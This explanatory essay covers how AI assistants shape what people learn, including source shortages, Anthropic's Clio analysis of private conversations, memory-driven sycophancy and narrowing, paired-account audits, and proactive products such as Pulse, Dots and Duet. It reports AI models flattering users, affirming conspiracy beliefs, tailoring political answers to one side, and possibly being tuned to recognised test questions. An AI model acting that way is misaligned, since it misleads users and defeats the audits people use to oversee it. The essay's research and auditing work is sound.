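A shortage of good pages can make chatbots' answers worse even without propaganda. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the news. They cited sources in 86% of their Hindi answers, compared with about 94% for the United States and Canada, and the Hindi answers were also less accurate. The researchers suggest that both problems arise when search finds too little relevant material. They found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how accurate it was, but six chatbots are too few to rule one out.

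An investigator can trace a false claim by reading the pages that the answer cites. If one of them contains the claim, that page is the likely source, and the company can confirm this by removing it from the search results and asking again. If none of them contains the claim, as in the Munich case, the model probably made it up. It also matters whether the cited pages are independent, because five sites that copy one article amount to a single source. The same is true of several assistants that rely on that article.

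The company can then demote or exclude the bad pages and treat copies as one source. But a list of banned sites applies to every user, so a mistake in the list creates a new shared error. Removing pages also worsens any shortage of sources. If the assistant finds almost nothing on a question in Hindi, it would do better to tell the user so.

### Looking across private conversations

Grok failed in public, but most answers are private, and only the company that runs the assistant holds them all.

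Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study such conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. Clio then groups similar answers, has Claude write a short description of each group, and discards groups with too few people or conversations. Researchers see only the descriptions and the totals.

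Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or lead them to act against their own values. At the severe level, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude told people that they really were the target of a conspiracy. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

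The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. When users' beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude had agreed with them, and less often because it had made something up. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones got more thumbs-up than average, which fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

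Most of these figures describe potential harm. The researchers found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, but people often don't return to report what they did next. The classifier could also rate conversations too high or too low. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked just 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

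Comparisons between versions of a model are more reliable, provided the classifier makes the same mistakes with both. A company would need about 31,000 conversations from each version to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 0.076% rate. Without a randomized comparison, the cause of a change is hard to identify. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were flagged rose during 2025, particularly after May, around the time of a new generation of Claude models. But the rise took months, and an update would normally have an immediate effect. The people who gave ratings may also have changed.

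Researchers who analyze logs also find mainly what they thought to look for. They could discover the problem with the symptom answers if they used Clio to check where each answer first mentions a doctor. If they checked only whether the answer mentions one, nearly every conversation would pass. Logs also don't show what people would have done without the assistant.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams chose the questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations through the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations in its study involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The teams could publish results inconvenient for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose the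 teams and ran the analysis.

The outside teams couldn't read the conversations either, so they had little chance of noticing when a badly worded question produced misleading categories. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected this had happened. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Researchers should therefore always allow the answer "nothing notable". Privacy limits how far such access can expand. Auditors at Imperial College London failed to identify any users from the pilot's results, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that the audit assumed an attacker who was too weak.

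Outsiders can check for changes without depending on the company by asking several assistants the same questions every day, as researchers did during the 2024 election. The date of a change then helps to identify its cause. An overnight change in one assistant's answers probably means that its company altered the model or the prompt, while a simultaneous change in several companies' assistants is more likely to come from a web page they all use. These tests normally consist of short exchanges from new accounts, so they would miss most of what Sharma and colleagues found, because in many of the severe cases Claude and the user had built up a false belief over dozens of messages. Companies may also tune their models to questions they recognise, so the researchers should keep some of the questions secret.

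Donated logs can fill part of this gap. Volunteers can export their chat histories or install a browser extension, as participants did in Robertson and colleagues' study of Google. This gives researchers real conversations, including follow-up questions and the effects of memory, and lets them compare several companies' assistants. But volunteers are rarely typical, and they can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Public collections of logs aren't typical either. Anthropic had the outside teams practise on WildChat, where casual and creative conversations are more common than on Claude. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's logs.

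Rare harms would be especially hard to find this way. If 500 volunteers each donated 200 conversations, and severe cases were as common as in the Claude study, the collection would contain about 76 severe cases. They might all come from a handful of people, and someone who believes the government is watching them is unlikely to volunteer. Common patterns would be much easier to find. A few hundred donated answers about symptoms would be enough to show that assistants usually mention seeing a doctor last.

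## Checking what memory does to answers

Most of the tests described so far put questions to an assistant in a new conversation with memory off. Many people use assistants with memory on. The assistant may have stored their job, diet and politics, so they can ask the same question as an investigator and get a different answer.

### How an assistant uses someone's past

Assistants can keep details about a user, such as that they are vegetarian, without any change to the model itself. As Tan, Sun and colleagues explain in *MemBubble* (2026), software saves past conversations or extracts information from them, picks out the items that seem relevant to a new question, and adds them to the text the model reads.

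ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, user-written instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram. What someone does on a feed can therefore affect the answers they get from an assistant.

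OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. The first version, in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version also updates stored memories, so a planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a past trip once the date has gone by.

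OpenAI gives an example of a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India and several food halls. With memory, it answers the same question by suggesting a day at the wildlife parks, stressing air conditioning, and warning that the food halls may not suit someone who dislikes cramped seating. This is still pull delivery, and the user chose the subject, but the system chose which parts of the user's past would affect the reply. Users can't fully check that choice, because the sources ChatGPT lists under an answer may not include everything that influenced it.

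OpenAI measures whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and preference following rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. An assistant could improve on all these measures while flattering its users more or offering them fewer options.

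### More variety between users, less for each one

As an invented example, suppose two people ask for an economics podcast, and the assistant names one of four shows each time. Without memory, it names each show 25% of the time, so two answers match 25% of the time, whether they go to the same person or to different people. With memory, it favors a different show for each person, naming that show 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Answers to different people then match only 16% of the time, but two answers to the same person match 52% of the time.

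If one of the shows is bad, memory makes it less likely that everybody hears about it, but memory also makes each person less likely to hear about the other three.

There is evidence for both effects. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical questions into their own accounts. One question asked for five companies. Answers from the API, with no user history, included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because apps and APIs can give different answers for other reasons.

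The extra variety wasn't always useful. On one multiple-choice medical question, different people's accounts gave all four options as answers, and three were wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

Tan and colleagues measured the variety of answers one user gets. They built 1,000 histories from real conversations, each with one conversation that revealed a preference and others unrelated to it. They then asked an open question in the same category as the preference but about a different situation, so that repeating the preference wasn't obviously the right response. Six models answered each question ten times, and another model grouped the answers that were essentially the same.

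Five memory systems reduced the entropy of the answers by an average of 34% compared with no memory. With memory, all ten answers were effectively the same in about 34% of cases, up from about 6% without it. For GPT-6 Sol, the memory system with the largest effect reduced entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.67, equivalent to going from 2.8 equally common answers to 1.6.

When the models received the whole history instead, entropy hardly changed on average. The narrowing therefore seems to come mainly from how memory systems condense and select a user's past. However, Tan and colleagues kept only questions that drew varied answers without memory, so the effect on everyday questions may be smaller. The size of the loss also varied with the length of the history, in a pattern that differed between memory systems, so a growing memory may affect some assistants' answers differently from others'.

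Whether personalisation keeps people different in the long run depends on what the assistant learns from. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of writers who gradually pick up an assistant's style while the assistant picks up theirs. Each writer has a preferred style and settles on a mixture of that and the assistant's, with a weight of λ on the assistant's. The assistant's updates come partly from that writer's own text, with a weight of ρ, and partly from the average of everyone's text. If λ is the same for all writers, the share of the original difference between any two of them that survives is

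remaining difference = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

If λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0, each writer nominally has a personal assistant, but all the assistants learn from the same average and become identical. Half of the original difference survives, the same as with one shared assistant. With the same λ, three-quarters of the difference survives if ρ is two-thirds. All of it survives if ρ is 1, but each assistant then writes exactly in its user's preferred style and offers no other. In a simulation of 100 writers, a score for the diversity of their styles rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ went from 0 to 1.

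The model covers style, not facts or opinions, and Thejaswi and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration. It still shows why we learn little from a product being called "personalised". An assistant that remembers someone's job but helps everyone write in the same voice would presumably have a ρ near 0 for style.

### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and collected about 90 messages from each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster had done something wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from it.

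| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with the conversation (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Oddly, a short profile raised sycophancy more than the conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. An investigator who compares a long history only with an empty conversation could therefore mistake an effect of the extra text for an effect of memory.

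Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a better control. They gave 14 models messages from invented users that invited agreement with doubtful claims, and counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added only about 4 points.

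Both studies used memory profiles that the researchers supplied, because companies don't offer their apps' memory features through the API. The second study also used deliberately provocative messages. So neither study shows how often ChatGPT's memory makes it too agreeable, but they do show that the risk varies greatly between models.

Memory also makes sycophancy harder to spot. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a belief can affect an answer even if the user doesn't restate it. Someone who once told ChatGPT that they distrust banks could later ask a neutral question about interest rates and get an answer that suits their suspicion. A test that compares trusting and suspicious wordings of the question would miss this, as would a reviewer who reads only the question and the answer.

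The assistant's original reply may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memories of conversations in which users had voiced misconceptions. With one memory system, Zep, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% if the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% if it had pushed back. When users had admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell sharply with every system. Accurate memories could also steer models towards correct answers. A company could therefore store the correction along with the belief, instead of just noting that "the user distrusts banks".

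Assistants with memory also use personal facts where they don't belong. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, partly on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Profiles and retrieved memories worsened the models' scores for irrelevant personalisation by an average of 45.9%. The researchers had planted memories close to the subject of each question to provoke this, so ordinary memories would probably intrude less. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that irrelevant personal memories changed the reasoning of four models by more than it normally varies.

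*OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential wording with memory on, and more over-personalisation with more sophisticated memory systems. But the instructions for answering with memory told the model to act as the user's friend, which could explain some of the deference.

How much assistants adapt their political answers to a user's views depends on the assistant and the subject. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed randomly assigned views before asking a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's side, and Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, and it also did so on gun control, which those users hadn't mentioned. On climate change and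 Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer. The users revealed their views within the same conversation, so the study doesn't show whether stored memories have the same effect.

Jain and colleagues found that a model has to infer someone's politics before it can reflect them. Students rated how well a model's short explanations of policy matched their own views. Giving the model their conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model had a very accurate estimate of their politics than when it had none.

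### Testing with paired accounts

An investigator can test a commercial memory feature by opening accounts with opposite histories. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, did this with ChatGPT. They gave one account liberal views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, gave a second account conservative views, and turned memory off in a third.

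The histories were hard to create because ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated a statement ten times, so they had to discuss their reasons with it. In 30 messages from the conservative account, they argued against diversity programmes and voiced doubts about vaccination, and ChatGPT replied with counterarguments. It stored these views only when they told it to remember them.

They then asked the same eight questions from all three accounts. The answers on how to improve America all included advice about education, but the conservative account's advice was about teaching American values, while the liberal account's was about poorly served schools and free or affordable college. Answers about science news and the effects of climate change were much the same. However, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked six of the questions only once per account, and when they repeated the question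 about general news on another day, the same account got mostly different stories. So some of the differences between accounts could be due to chance.

A stronger test needs many repeats on each of several dates. The two histories should be about equally long and cover the same subjects, so that only the opinions differ. The questions should include one with a settled answer, one about values, one that asks for recommendations, and one that memory shouldn't affect, such as a sum. Investigators should also count refusals, since Timoneda's results show that an assistant can treat users differently by answering some and refusing others.

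Asking the questions could change the memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they can use existing memories but don't create or update any. They also have an "Unpersonalized" option, which provides the comparison without memory. Ordinary conversations should continue on the accounts between test dates, or the memory will have nothing new to store.

Suppose the user of one account trusts central banks, the user of the other is suspicious of them, and both ask whether raising interest rates lowers inflation. Raters score each answer from 1 to 7 on how strongly it supports the claim. The averages below are invented.

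| Account | Week 1 | Week 12 | Change | Change beyond the account without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6.2 | 6.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Suspicious | 5.6 | 4.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Memory off | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 | – |

The difference between the two users grows from 0.6 points in week 1 to 1.4 in week 12. The last column shows how much each account drifted. The answers without memory also fell slightly, perhaps because the company updated the model, so the investigator subtracts that change from the others. The remaining drift accounts for the whole 0.8-point increase, and three-quarters of it happened in the suspicious account.

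If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and each average comes from 100 answers, chance would typically move a figure in the last column by about 0.2. The trusting account's drift could easily be due to chance, while the suspicious account's probably isn't. A single account could still have an unusual memory, so the investigator should create perhaps ten accounts of each kind and check whether most accounts of the same kind drift the same way.

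For recommendations, the investigator can count matches, as in the podcast example. If matches within an account become more common between week 1 and week 12, but don't in the account without memory, memory is narrowing what that user hears about.

Scripted accounts don't react to answers as people do, so it would be useful to also ask volunteers to paste the same questions every week into two temporary chats, one that uses their memories and one that doesn't. Comparing each volunteer's two chats avoids the differences in location or subscription that would confuse a comparison between people. This would also help check the simulated users, since Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that invented profiles tended to produce even more varied answers than real accounts.

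### Memory compared with a personalised feed

Researchers already use artificial accounts to test feeds for drift. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used automated TikTok accounts that looked like American users, with videos labelled by topic and by stance on subjects such as vaccination. A feed can drift in subject by showing more and more videos about vaccines to someone who watched one. An assistant's user normally picks the subject, so investigators should look for drift in the slant of the answers and in the options they leave out.

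The two kinds of personalisation may also affect variety in opposite ways. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research in which traditional recommendation algorithms made users' consumption more alike without significantly narrowing what any one user consumed. In the experiments on memory, answers differed more between users but varied less for each user. These results can't be compared directly, because the first concern what people consumed from a feed and the second concern answers to identical questions. But a company that adds memory to reduce correlated answers could cause the narrowing that people have long feared from feeds.

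An assistant's memory is easier to remove than a feed's influence. Ranking on X seems to have had a lasting effect through the accounts it led people to follow. Someone who opens an unpersonalised chat immediately gets answers that don't draw on their stored history, although what they read before may still shape their questions.

The evidence that assistants create personal echo chambers is incomplete. Studies have found that memory can make answers more agreeable and less varied, and that some assistants adapt to a user's politics, but none measured whether people's beliefs became more extreme as a result. The British trial tested a deliberately agreeable GPT-4o, but it reported only average effects, so it doesn't settle the question either.

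The missing study would randomly turn a commercial assistant's memory on for some people and off for others, then compare their beliefs after several months. Companies could run it when they release a memory feature in stages. OpenAI, for example, introduced its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States first and planned to extend it to free users and other countries over the following weeks. A company could randomly choose which free users get such a feature first and have the rest wait a few months.

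## Assessing assistants that write before they are asked

An assistant can use memory to change its answers to the questions people ask, and a proactive assistant, which starts contact or work without a fresh request, can also use it to decide what to raise. OpenAI's Dots, released in September 2026, might detect that someone's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal before they have thought about it. The company then influences which subjects people think about, as a company that runs a feed does, and its model also writes what they read.

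### From a trigger to a message

The products differ, but sending an unrequested message generally takes six steps. With the internet bill, they might go like this:

1. Watch for a trigger. It could be a time, such as seven in the morning, or an event, such as an email from the internet provider.
2. Gather candidate subjects. The software searches the inbox, calendar, past chats and perhaps the news. It finds the higher bill, a friend's birthday, a sale on running shoes and a story about the local election.
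3. Choose some. There is room for two, and the software picks the ones it scores as most useful, or the ones the user is most likely to open.
4. Write them up. A model explains that the bill rose from £32 to £41 and that two other providers charge less.
5. Send them, as a text, a notification or a card in an app.
6. Learn from the reaction. If the user opens the message about the bill and ignores the one about shoes, later choices may change.

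Like a feed, an assistant that writes before it is asked gathers material, chooses from it and learns. Subjects compete for a limited number of slots, so if the shoes get one, the election may not. Unlike a feed, which chooses among finished posts, the assistant chooses subjects and then writes about them for a single reader. That reader doesn't see other people's likes or angry replies. Authors don't find out that a message did well, although a shop might learn which of its emails tend to get into people's briefs.

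An investigator has to look for two kinds of harm, amplification of some subjects over others and mistakes or slants that many of the messages share. Amplification may be easier to measure than in chat answers, because a proactive assistant that lists candidates before choosing leaves a record of what it dropped, provided the company keeps the list. Dividing a subject's share of the messages by its share of the candidates gives an amplification ratio. There may be no such list if one model gathers, chooses and writes in a single pass.

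### ChatGPT Pulse, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released Pulse on September 25, 2025, as a preview for Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that an assistant that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask. Pulse did research overnight and delivered the results the next morning as illustrated cards, which the user could skim, open or ask about. A card might suggest a quick dinner or the next step in training for a triathlon. At a briefing that Platformer attended, the examples included Halloween costumes and sightseeing for an upcoming trip.

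According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, five kinds of signal determined what Pulse wrote about: the user's stored memories, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of cards, their requests for the next day, any apps they had connected, and news and trends. Gmail and Google Calendar were off unless users turned them on, but Pulse didn't work without memory. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) pointed out that this kind of product could encourage people to share more of their private data.

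Most of these signals differ from person to person. News and trends are the most likely to put the same subject on many people's cards on the same morning, so they are a good place for an investigator to start. OpenAI also included subjects "adjacent" to those the user had already explored, aiming to balance familiar topics with new ones. These adjacent subjects resemble the posts X shows people from accounts they don't follow, because the user has expressed the least interest in them and the system has the most freedom to choose.

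Unlike most feeds, each day's Pulse had an end. In OpenAI's illustration, the last screen read "That's all for today" and listed some ideas for tomorrow. OpenAI wrote that it didn't mean Pulse to keep people scrolling. A short list limits how long people spend on it, but it also makes the choice of subjects matter more. If none of six cards covers the election, the user can't scroll on to a story about it, as they might in a feed of 200 posts.

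OpenAI also checked every topic for harmful content. Like other per-item reviews, this check could miss problems in the selection as a whole. Every card could pass every morning even if the selection left the same important subject out of everyone's cards.

The design would also have made Pulse hard to study afterwards. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. A user couldn't look back over a month of cards and count the topics, so researchers would have needed volunteers to save every card.

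In mid-2026, OpenAI gave Pro users 14 days' notice that it was retiring Pulse and moving its daily updates into scheduled tasks. It explained that proactive features had been most useful when they were "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". It had also seen strong engagement with tasks after adding them to Pulse. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, now lists articles on scheduled tasks and Dots but none on Pulse.

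OpenAI gave no figures, so its explanation doesn't establish that people ignored the cards. We would expect people to engage more with tasks anyway, because someone who sets up a task already wants the result. OpenAI launched Dots soon after the retirement, which shows that it hadn't given up on unrequested messages.

### Scheduled briefs and system-picked subjects

OpenAI's notice retiring Pulse advises people who liked it to ask ChatGPT for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails". Someone who does this has scheduled the brief, but the system still picks the subjects, much as it did in Pulse. Moving from Pulse to scheduled tasks therefore does not necessarily give that choice back to the user, although VentureBeat described tasks as manual and Pulse as more automated when Pulse launched.

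An investigator should therefore record the timing and the subject separately.

| Message | What starts it? | Who picked the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of free local events every Friday | The user's schedule | The user |
| A daily digest of whatever might be useful | The user's schedule | The system |
| An alert when a flight costs less than £200 | An event the user described | The user |
| An unexpected text about a higher internet bill | An event the system noticed | The system |

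A company that counted only unscheduled messages would leave out the daily digest, which may have more influence than an occasional text on what the reader thinks about. The schedule still matters, because the reader has agreed to the contact and knows when to expect it.

Some messages fall between these rows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as one that writes a summary whenever new information arrives in a work channel. The user picks the channel, but their colleagues determine how often the assistant writes.

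Requests can also go out of date. Someone who asks in March for news of two-bedroom flats and signs a lease in May may still be getting listings in July. OpenAI warned of a similar problem with Pulse, which might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. A log should therefore record when the user last confirmed each request, so that a message sent under a forgotten one doesn't count as fully requested.

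### Muse, Dots, Duet and Dreambeans

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that people message in its own app or on WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than typical chatbots. In its announcement, Meta (2026) says that Muse keeps working after users close the app, contacts them again when something changes, and makes suggestions without a prompt. For instance, it can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

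Muse also has a Feed. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler thinks it is a clever way to help people who can't think of anything to ask, though he gives explicit nudges more credit (*Profoundly Proactive*, 2026). Meta's announcement doesn't mention the Feed or explain how Muse chooses its suggestions, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse favours suggestions people will find useful or ones they will tap.

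The recipe example shows how a feed can influence an assistant. Instagram's ranking may have put the video in front of the user, and once they save it, Muse can turn it into a shopping trip. According to Social Media Today, Muse connects to people's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. Meta says that Muse doesn't share conversations with the company's ad systems, and The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* reports that Meta also says the product carries no advertising. Even so, a video that a brand paid to promote on Instagram could still end up in Muse's suggestions.

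OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. Each subscriber's "dot" works in the background on its own cloud computer. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In late October, OpenAI began letting some American Pro users text their dots, which can text first.

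*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company limited the first release of Dots because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. It also turned Dots on by default for companies on the Enterprise plan, which in September had to switch it on themselves.

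Anthropic's Claude Duet is at an earlier stage. Anthropic opened a research preview on October 21 (Anthropic, 2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that paying subscribers have to join a waitlist. According to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, Duet sends a brief each morning and then "goes quiet until something needs you". BriefTea's *Anthropic's new Claude Duet app messages you before you ask* reports that Duet checks connected apps every few hours.

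Anthropic's sample brief is for somebody opening a café in Chicago. Duet reports that 33 of the 41 items on the opening checklist are done or on track, that it is monitoring seven, and that one needs the owner today. The owner can ignore 40 items, which is helpful if Duet has sorted them correctly. But if one of the 33 is in trouble, the owner has no reason to look at it. *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, mentions Anthropic's warning that Duet can misjudge what is urgent.

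Google's Dreambeans is the closest of these products to Pulse. *Google tests proactive AI guidance app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test in June in which the app used Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and search history to produce a finite set of daily stories. When a Google product manager got an email confirming a delivery of puppy treats, Dreambeans offered tips on using them for training. Hutchinson found the idea potentially helpful but also "a little intrusive".

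| Product | What triggers contact? | What does it choose? | What needs approval? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A change, a task that needs approval, or a suggestion | Suggestions that draw on the user's goals, memory and apps | Sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases | United States, September 2026 |
| Dots | Ongoing tasks and changes in connected apps | Problems, savings and next steps | Sensitive actions, such as a refund request | Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide, December 2026 |
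| Duet | The morning brief, or something that seems urgent | Which items to include and when to interrupt | Messages, payments, signatures and deletions | US waitlist, October 2026 |
| Dreambeans | A daily edition | Stories based on the user's Google data | Use of that data | Test, June 2026 |

The approval rules for Muse, Dots and Duet mostly protect people's money, accounts and reputations, not their attention. A dot needs approval before it requests a refund for the television, but by then the system has already prioritized the television over, say, a subscription the user has forgotten to cancel. A person can therefore approve every action and still have very little say in what they spend their time on.

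People can also approve requests too hastily. In Anthropic's sample, Duet asks the café owner to pay a $640 fee for a health permit, and the payment request expires in eight minutes. There may be a good security reason for the short limit, but it leaves little time to check the amount. A company could easily test whether people catch fewer wrong charges when a countdown is running.

### One rule behind four million different messages

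Suppose 50 million people get a morning brief from the same assistant, and 8% of them, or four million, have told it that they are often tired. All numbers in this example are invented. The brief has room for one health item. The assistant has three candidates for these people and is set to pick the one they are most likely to open.

| Candidate | Average chance that the user opens it | Share of tired users who get it |
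|---|---|---|
| Magnesium supplements | 9% | 90% |
| Better sleep habits | 7% | 10% |
| A blood test for low iron | 6% | 0% |

(The chances vary from person to person, which is why sleep habits sometimes win.)

The model then writes 3.6 million different messages about magnesium. A nurse reads about magnesium and night shifts, a new father reads about broken sleep, and a student reads about exams. Every message is accurate and includes the caveat that the evidence is mixed. A reviewer would pass them all, and a test that compared their wording might well rate them as quite varied.

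If the investigator labels the subjects instead, the pattern is obvious. The chance that two tired users get the same subject is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, compared with 33% if the assistant chose at random among the candidates. Relative to that random choice, the amplification ratio is 0.9 / 0.33 = 2.7 for magnesium and zero for the blood test.

This matters even if the message about magnesium harms nobody. With a random choice, 1.33 million people would have got the item on blood tests, and about 80,000 would have opened it. If one in twenty of those had then had a test, there would have been 4,000 tests. If one test in ten had found a shortage of iron, 400 people would have found out why they were tired. The other 3,600 tests would have found nothing and cost somebody money. Doctors would have to judge whether the random choice is better, but the rule that favours opening gives nobody the chance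 to consider this.

The assistant also can't correct itself from users' reactions, because it gets reactions only to what it sends. If 12% of people would open the item on blood tests but the assistant never sends it, its data won't show this. A company could solve the problem by choosing items at random for 5% of the tired users. Each candidate would then reach about 67,000 people, which is more than enough to measure how many open it, and investigators would also get their baseline.

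Even with more random choice, however, the rule would still favor subjects that people like to open, which aren't necessarily the ones they need. To change that, the company would have to score candidates by something else, such as whether people later say the item was useful or whether a doctor would consider it relevant.

### The benefits people report

The best argument for proactive assistants, which OpenAI made for Pulse, is that people can't ask about what they don't know exists. The tenants in the earlier example lost money because nobody told them about a free dispute service. A system that read an email about a withheld deposit and mentioned the service could help people like them. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, also pointed out in VentureBeat's report that wealthy people have always had assistants who do this sort of thing.

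Users have given their own examples. Isaac Seiler, one of the students who tried Pulse before its launch, had been discussing how to arrange time off during a stay in Taiwan. Pulse advised them on when train tickets go on sale, which Seiler said they would never have looked up. Siegler gets useful reminders of deadlines, and likes that an agent can find emails related to a question faster than a person could. In *OpenAI's Dots*, the reviewer John Voorhees reports using a dot more and more in the days after setting it up. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* describes a reviewer whose dot spotted something the reviewer had completely missed.

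These reports are believable, and they show that unrequested messages can be worth having, but not how often. OpenAI picked the student's example from a set of favourites. Technology reviewers like new products more than most people do, and they wrote within days or weeks. People also remember when an assistant caught something, but may never learn what it failed to mention. OpenAI adds that many of the students began to find Pulse useful once they told it what they wanted to see, which supports letting users pick subjects more than it supports picking for them.

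Siegler thinks that even five minutes saved per task adds up. So does the time spent on useless messages. If a useful message saves five minutes and every message takes one minute of attention, more than one message in five has to be useful for the user to save time overall. If each message takes three minutes because the user loses their place in other work, more than three in five have to be useful.

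### Experiments that would measure the effects

Reviews can't show how disruptive an interruption is or what people would have done without the message. In the first autocomplete experiment, biased suggestions swayed even the people who accepted none of them. An assistant's unopened messages might likewise change what people worry about, because the notification on a locked screen already shows the subject. So the share of messages that people accept is a poor measure of influence.

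The share of people who act after getting a message is a poor measure of the message's benefit, because some would have acted anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people who get a message about a higher internet bill switch provider or negotiate, and that 25% would have done so without it. The message then raised the rate by only 15 percentage points. The company can measure this effect by randomly holding back some of the messages that the assistant has decided to send and comparing the two groups. About 150 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a difference that large. The company shouldn't hold back warnings about fraud or anything else where a delay could do serious damage.

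Measuring interruption needs a different comparison. The company could send some messages immediately and hold others for a single midday batch, then see how long people take to return to what they were doing and whether they still deal with the matter in time. If people deal with the batched messages in time, sending them immediately interrupts people without any benefit.

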